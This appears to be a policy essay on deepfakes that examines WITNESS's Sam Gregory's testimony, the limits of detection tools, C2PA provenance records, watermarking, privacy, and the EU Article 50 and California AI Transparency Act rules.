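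Gregory wrote that such denials were the most common kind of incident in WITNESS's work on suspected deepfakes, but he gave no count. WITNESS does much of that work through its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, launched in March 2023 to connect journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups with forensic experts. Because people send the force recordings they cannot verify themselves, its cases can show that the tactic is real and hard to rebut, but not how often people use it elsewhere.

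The few published numbers do not obviously support him. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* reports that about 40 experts analysed dozens of clips during the Force's pilot, and that four of the six high-impact cases they examined in depth were audio fakes. The Force chose those six for their importance, so the other clips may have been different. WITNESS staff have since repeated the general point, again without figures. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) says that false claims that authentic content was AI-made were "rising even faster" than AI manipulation.

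Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* quotes Gregory's later account of three audio cases that experts examined. They established that a recording of a politician calling a voter gullible was real, as were recordings that another politician had dismissed as AI-made. They could not decide whether a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader seemed to call for bombing civilians was real, and a suspect can exploit an undecided result almost as easily as a finding of forgery.

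Proving a recording genuine is harder than proving it fake. Detection software can expose a forgery by finding traces of the generator, but finding none may only mean that the software cannot detect that generator's output, or that a human impersonator made the recording. Wojciak and anlen describe a team that cloned the voice of the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure and compared the clone with a leaked recording. In another case, a linguist's analysis of speech rhythm and grammar helped confirm that a recording of former Bolivian president Evo Morales was authentic. Few newsrooms could carry out either kind of analysis on their own.

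Gregory argued that free online detectors had made matters worse when the general public used them. If five tools each wrongly flag 15% of genuine clips, and their errors are independent, someone who tries all five on a genuine clip has a 56% chance of getting at least one "fake" verdict to post. Real tools share some weaknesses, so the true chance is probably lower. In a Georgian court case, a detector flagged a video offered as evidence against protesters. Experts found that it had reacted to blurring and a red circle added to highlight part of the scene. Without their analysis, the tool's verdict could have discredited the footage.

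### Who gets the tools

Gregory wanted detection tools mainly for trained users, alongside records of how media was made. The detection equity gap he described was partly a lack of access to these tools, but the tools also tend to work worst on the material that journalists and human rights defenders receive. In the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force's 2025 cases, experts had trouble with Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic, which were missing from the tools' training data. Many detectors look for faces, so they could not help with footage of the bombing of Evin prison in Tehran.

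WITNESS turned this experience into criteria for judging detectors. Ordinary accuracy tests cover little of what anlen and Wojciak (2025), in *TRIED*, ask of a tool:

- It should work on the compressed, noisy files that people actually share.
- It should explain its results clearly.
- Its intended users should be able to afford and operate it.
- Its developers should build and distribute it fairly.
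- Someone should keep it up to date as generators change.
- It should fit in with other methods of verification.

One of anlen and Wojciak's cases shows why the first criterion matters. A video purporting to show the president of the Philippines snorting cocaine was too poor in quality for detection tools to assess. Their benchmark is a checklist and does not give a score, so a newsroom choosing between two products would still need a test like the one Chandra and colleagues ran. The criteria can also conflict. A detailed explanation helps a journalist but, as anlen and Wojciak acknowledge, may also show a forger what to remove.

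WITNESS has also set up a regional version of the Force in Brazil for the October 2026 elections, according to its *Reality Check*. This gives some fact-checkers the expertise they lack, but a network that analysed dozens of clips in its pilot cannot serve every newsroom that needs help.

Gregory did not say which agencies should fund the research he requested, but Connolly named DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF). In March 2024, DARPA announced that technology from the successor to Doermann's MediFor programme was ready for wider use, and began a public catalogue of the open-source tools. In April 2025, the NSF said it would no longer support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe free speech, which could include some work on deepfakes. To use the software in DARPA's catalogue, a small newsroom still needs someone who can run it and interpret the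 results.

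## Provenance, or showing how media was made

Detection software analyzes a finished file to guess how it was made. A provenance record removes much of the guesswork because the camera or AI tool stores that information when it creates the file. Gregory wanted both, since a forger can leave the record out. His written statement to the House Oversight Committee compares three ways to disclose AI use: visible labels, signed records such as those of the C2PA, and invisible watermarks.

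### Labels, signed records and watermarks

A visible label is a caption or logo such as "Made with AI". Gregory thought labels could help in a few settings, such as election advertising. But anyone can crop or cover a label, and specialised tools can remove one without leaving a trace. Days after OpenAI launched its Sora app, websites were offering to erase the logo from its videos. Labels also work only if viewers notice them and understand the wording.

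A signed record travels inside the file. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street, and a newspaper then uses AI to remove a passer-by. Under the C2PA standard, the process works like this:

1. The camera takes the picture and writes some statements about it, such as the camera model and the time. (An image generator would state that AI had made the picture.)
2. The camera computes a hash of the image, a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel, and adds it to the record.
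3. The camera signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate showing which company vouches for that key.
4. The newspaper's editing program writes a new record, which lists the removal of the passer-by, contains a hash of the edited picture and links back to the camera's record. The program signs this with its own key.
5. A reader's software recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and checks the signatures and certificates. If everything matches, nobody has altered the picture since the newspaper signed it.

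The reader learns that a camera took the picture and that AI removed something from it.

The hash makes tampering obvious, but it also makes the record fragile. WITNESS (2026) explained in a letter to a California senator that cropping a picture or saving it in another format breaks the link by design. The program that crops it can sign a new record pointing back to the old one, but many don't. WITNESS reviewed records on major platforms and found this to be one of the most common ways of losing provenance, though it gave no figures. A user can also delete the record or take a screenshot. Gregory noted that software can reconnect a picture to a lost record, but only if a copy of the record is stored and can be looked up, for example through a watermark in the picture.

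An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny pixel changes readable by matching software. Gregory gave Google's SynthID as an example and wrote that such marks increasingly survived cropping, filters, colour changes and compression. But a platform needs the right detector for each company's watermark, and in 2023 the companies had no shared standard.

Open-source models were a bigger problem because their users can remove the watermark by deleting the line of code that adds it. Gregory cited an estimate that people had made more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories. He thought Meta's Stable Signature research was promising because it builds the watermark into the model. Users can't remove that watermark by deleting a line of code, but someone who has the model can still try to retrain it without the watermark.

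### Why a yes/no label misleads

Gregory expected most images, video and audio to involve AI, so a yes/no label would not distinguish a photograph with a retouched sky from an invented massacre. He wanted viewers to see the "recipe", meaning which parts AI had made and what people had done to them. Only a signed record holds that much detail, but it is easily lost, so he proposed combining it with watermarks or other signals that confirm the use of AI. He also insisted that disclosing the use of AI should not imply deception.

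Meta soon ran into the problem he described. In 2024 it began labeling pictures "Made with AI" when their metadata recorded the use of AI tools. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after small corrections, and in July Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

But few people will open a detailed record while scrolling through videos. WITNESS conceded in its comments on a draft European code that a clear signal at the start probably does more than expecting users to look through provenance details. For a wholly synthetic video of an explosion, "AI made this" is most of what a viewer needs to know. Gregory's argument is strongest for partly synthetic media, and a short label that opens the full record would work for both kinds.

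### Showing how, but not who

Gregory answered Burlison's question about surveillance by distinguishing how media was made from who made it. In the House Oversight Committee's transcript, he gives the example of a political satirist. Viewers may need to know that the satirist used AI to alter a video, but they don't need the satirist's name, which some governments would want.

In his written statement, Gregory added that provenance systems should not collect personal data by default. He said Congress could require disclosure for AI-made content in "certain very specific cases", but provenance for other content should always be opt-in. People should also be able to redact sensitive details. He cited social networks' "real name" policies as evidence that many people, including survivors of domestic violence, need anonymity.

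Timmons proposed nearly the opposite, asking whether Congress could require a location, IP address, time and date on AI-made video and make it illegal to create such video without them. He noted that his iPhone already records where he takes a photograph. Doermann answered that the people making harmful deepfakes would not follow the rule. Timmons replied that Congress could at least start with people in the United States. This is a reasonable point, since a schoolboy using a commercial app might never try to remove marks that the app adds automatically.

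Timmons then suggested that a video without the data must be malicious and that AI could find and delete such videos. Doermann agreed this was possible in theory but warned that people could forge the marks, even the "fingerprints" that cameras leave in their images. Anyone can edit ordinary phone metadata, but a signed C2PA record is much harder to forge. A more serious problem is that social platforms routinely remove metadata from uploads, so Timmons's rule would have deleted an enormous number of genuine videos. The rule would also have revealed the maker's location to anyone who opened the file.

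Truepic's capture software raises a milder version of the same privacy problem. The time and location it seals into each file often identify the photographer without naming them, for example when someone films soldiers from a balcony. Location is useful in other work, such as recording damage to buildings in Ukraine, where Truepic and Microsoft had supplied the technology to partners of the US aid agency. Truepic's method meets Gregory's limits if its use is voluntary and people can remove the location before they publish.

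Information about how someone made a picture can also reveal who made it. Ibrahim proposed that AI models invisibly mark every image, so that police could decode the mark and trace abusive material. If each mark includes a unique number, and the company stores that number with the user's account, the company can identify the user. That would help catch someone who makes sexual deepfakes of classmates, but the same records would also expose a satirist.

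This is one reason Gregory's request for a comprehensive data privacy law mattered to the rest of his plan. A rule about what viewers can see does not limit what companies keep. Gregory wrote that privacy legislation would support responsible transparency rules and reduce other harms. The American Privacy Rights Act, introduced in the House in 2024, would have been such a law, but it never reached a floor vote.

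### The citizen journalist and the state broadcaster

Gregory asked the subcommittee to imagine a citizen journalist who films real events but cannot use provenance tools, because they are unavailable or would put her in danger. In the same scenario, a foreign state broadcaster attaches perfect provenance credentials to everything it airs. Viewers who treat credentials as proof of truth would believe the broadcaster and doubt the journalist, even if its reporting were worthless.

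Gregory is right about what credentials can prove. A broadcaster's signature can show which camera recorded a crowd and how an editor cut the footage, but not whether officials paid the crowd to be there or whether the presenter named the right city. A camera that signs its pictures will even sign a photo of a screen showing a deepfake. In September 2025, a technical flaw in Nikon's Z6III let a photographer use the multiple-exposure mode to get the camera to sign an image that should not have qualified. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates.

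Missing credentials are harder to interpret, and what they indicate depends on how common credentials are. Suppose half of a set of suspicious videos are fake and none of the fakes have credentials. If 5% of the genuine videos have them, a video without credentials has a 51% chance of being fake, so the viewer learns almost nothing from their absence. If 90% of the genuine videos have them, the chance rises to 91%.

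The more widely Gregory's proposal was adopted, therefore, the harder it would make life for his citizen journalist. People who knew why her video had no credentials could ignore their absence, but strangers would not know. Opt-in rules mean she doesn't have to reveal data, but she would still face suspicion once almost everyone else had opted in. WITNESS (2026) argued that "the right to remain unverified matters as much as the ability to verify." Even if a government stops officials from penalising unsigned footage, it can't easily stop viewers from distrusting it.

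### Pipeline responsibility

Gregory called for a pipeline of responsibility because he did not want viewers to carry the main burden of working out what was real. His written list of everyone who must take part included technology companies and the people who create or consume synthetic media.

Every company needs to be involved because any one of them can undo what the others have done. If a model maker, an app maker and a platform each preserved provenance 90% of the time, and their failures were independent, only about 73% of files would reach viewers with the data intact. Viewers would still need a tool to read that data. Gregory thought it unreasonable to expect people to try a different detector for each company's watermark, so he asked for shared standards that machines could read.

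Gregory did not say in detail how legal liability should be divided. He also did not say what a company should do when a customer changes an open model and removes its watermark. California's legislators, open-source companies and WITNESS later disagreed on that question.

### What companies and the federal government did

C2PA has spread widely since the hearing. At the time, Ibrahim named Microsoft, Adobe and Stability AI as companies that had launched products or made commitments, and Truepic had begun working with the chipmaker Qualcomm. OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to its images in 2024. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in August 2025, attach them to every photograph taken with the standard camera app. Google signs each photograph with a different key so that outsiders cannot link two pictures to the same phone. This is consistent with Gregory's "how, not who" principle,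 but the credentials are added by default rather than opt-in.

Platforms have been much worse at showing the data. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video containing Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was not real, and they had to open the description to see it. The publication Indicator tested about 500 AI-made posts on several platforms that year and found that only around 30% were correctly labeled. These tests measured labels rather than how many records survived, but together with WITNESS's review they suggest that much of the information disappears after the generator adds it.

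Section 4.5 of President Biden's executive order, the federal effort Gregory cited, did not fix this. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, published the resulting report in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The research survived, but there was no federal duty to enforce, because the order had never required private companies to mark their content.

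### The European rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that machines can detect, and generally requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it. On 10 June, the European Commission announced a voluntary code to help companies comply, in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission concluded on 8 July that the code adequately covered the relevant duties, according to MLGTS's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), and adopted separate guidelines on 20 July. Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026.

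WITNESS helped draft the code and welcomed its use of several kinds of marking at once, which Gregory had recommended in 2023. But the final version requires only a basic "made by AI" flag and encourages a fuller record of the content's origin and edits. European companies can therefore comply with something close to the yes/no label Gregory had warned about. The code also encourages, but does not require, marking for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves.

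WITNESS's position became stricter after Gregory testified. He had accepted compulsory disclosure of AI-made content only in very specific cases. In its comments on the code's second draft, WITNESS asked for mandatory records of the tools, models and operations behind AI-made content, with default protection for data that could identify people or original source files. This still separates how content was made from who made it, but makes disclosing the former compulsory far more often than Gregory had proposed. The change makes sense because voluntary records often disappear. But it depends on keeping the two kinds of data separate, which is difficult when a detailed editing history could itself identify someone.

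### California

California has gone further towards the recipe. Its AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act Arrives Alongside Europe's Article 50* explains that legislators moved the date to match Europe's. The law also influenced Europe. In Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), which gives the date a day early, the chairs of the European group on marking credit it with an "instrumental role" in their negotiations.

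Governor Gavin Newsom signed a revision, SB 1000, on 30 September, and it took effect immediately. It removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the law now reaches far more AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Developers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still put a hidden disclosure, where technically feasible, in images, video and audio that their systems create or substantially alter.

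The text published by CalMatters (2026) requires this disclosure to give the developer's name, the system and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It does not require a full account of every edit. Developers must also provide a free tool for reading the disclosure, which generally may not reveal personal information without the person's express consent.

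The law nearly adopts the principle of "how, not who." It defines "system provenance data" as information that cannot reasonably be associated with a particular user, but a developer could still keep its own list matching unique identifiers to accounts. The law limits what developers may collect from users of the checking tool, but that does not settle what they may keep about users of the generator. Becker's announcement says that consumers will "in many cases" be able to find out who created content, which Gregory wanted to avoid.

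From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data, tell users when it shows that AI made or substantially altered something, and let them inspect the data. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) also prohibits platforms from knowingly stripping the data or digital signatures, to the extent technically feasible. A platform that compresses every upload surely knows that this breaks C2PA signatures, but lawyers could argue about whether that counts as knowingly stripping them.

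To close part of this gap, WITNESS asked legislators to require a developer's own system to add an updated disclosure, linked to the original, when it crops or resizes marked content. The final law did not include this amendment. It exempts cropping, resizing and format changes from the duty to add a new disclosure, and has no rule for what should happen to an existing one.

WITNESS also wanted to keep a provision that would end the licence of any customer who modified an AI system to remove its disclosures. GitHub, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs objected that this was incompatible with open-source licensing. Under the final law, a developer that knows of a violation by an identifiable customer has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. A customer who receives a warning must fix the system or stop using it, and report back within 96 hours. If the customer does not comply,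 the developer must inform the state's attorney general.

Of these laws, this one comes closest to Gregory's pipeline because it gives duties to developers, their customers and platforms. But developers do not have to monitor their customers, and they cannot warn an anonymous person who has downloaded a model. Someone who deletes the watermark code on a home computer will therefore probably escape the rule, as Gregory suggested with his 2023 example.

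From 2028, the law will require camera makers to offer users the option of a hidden disclosure, according to GovBuddy's summary of the 2025 amendment. Gregory's opt-in rule would require that option to be off until the user turns it on. Becker says devices "will also begin embedding" information about when, where and how people made content, which sounds more like a setting that is on by default.
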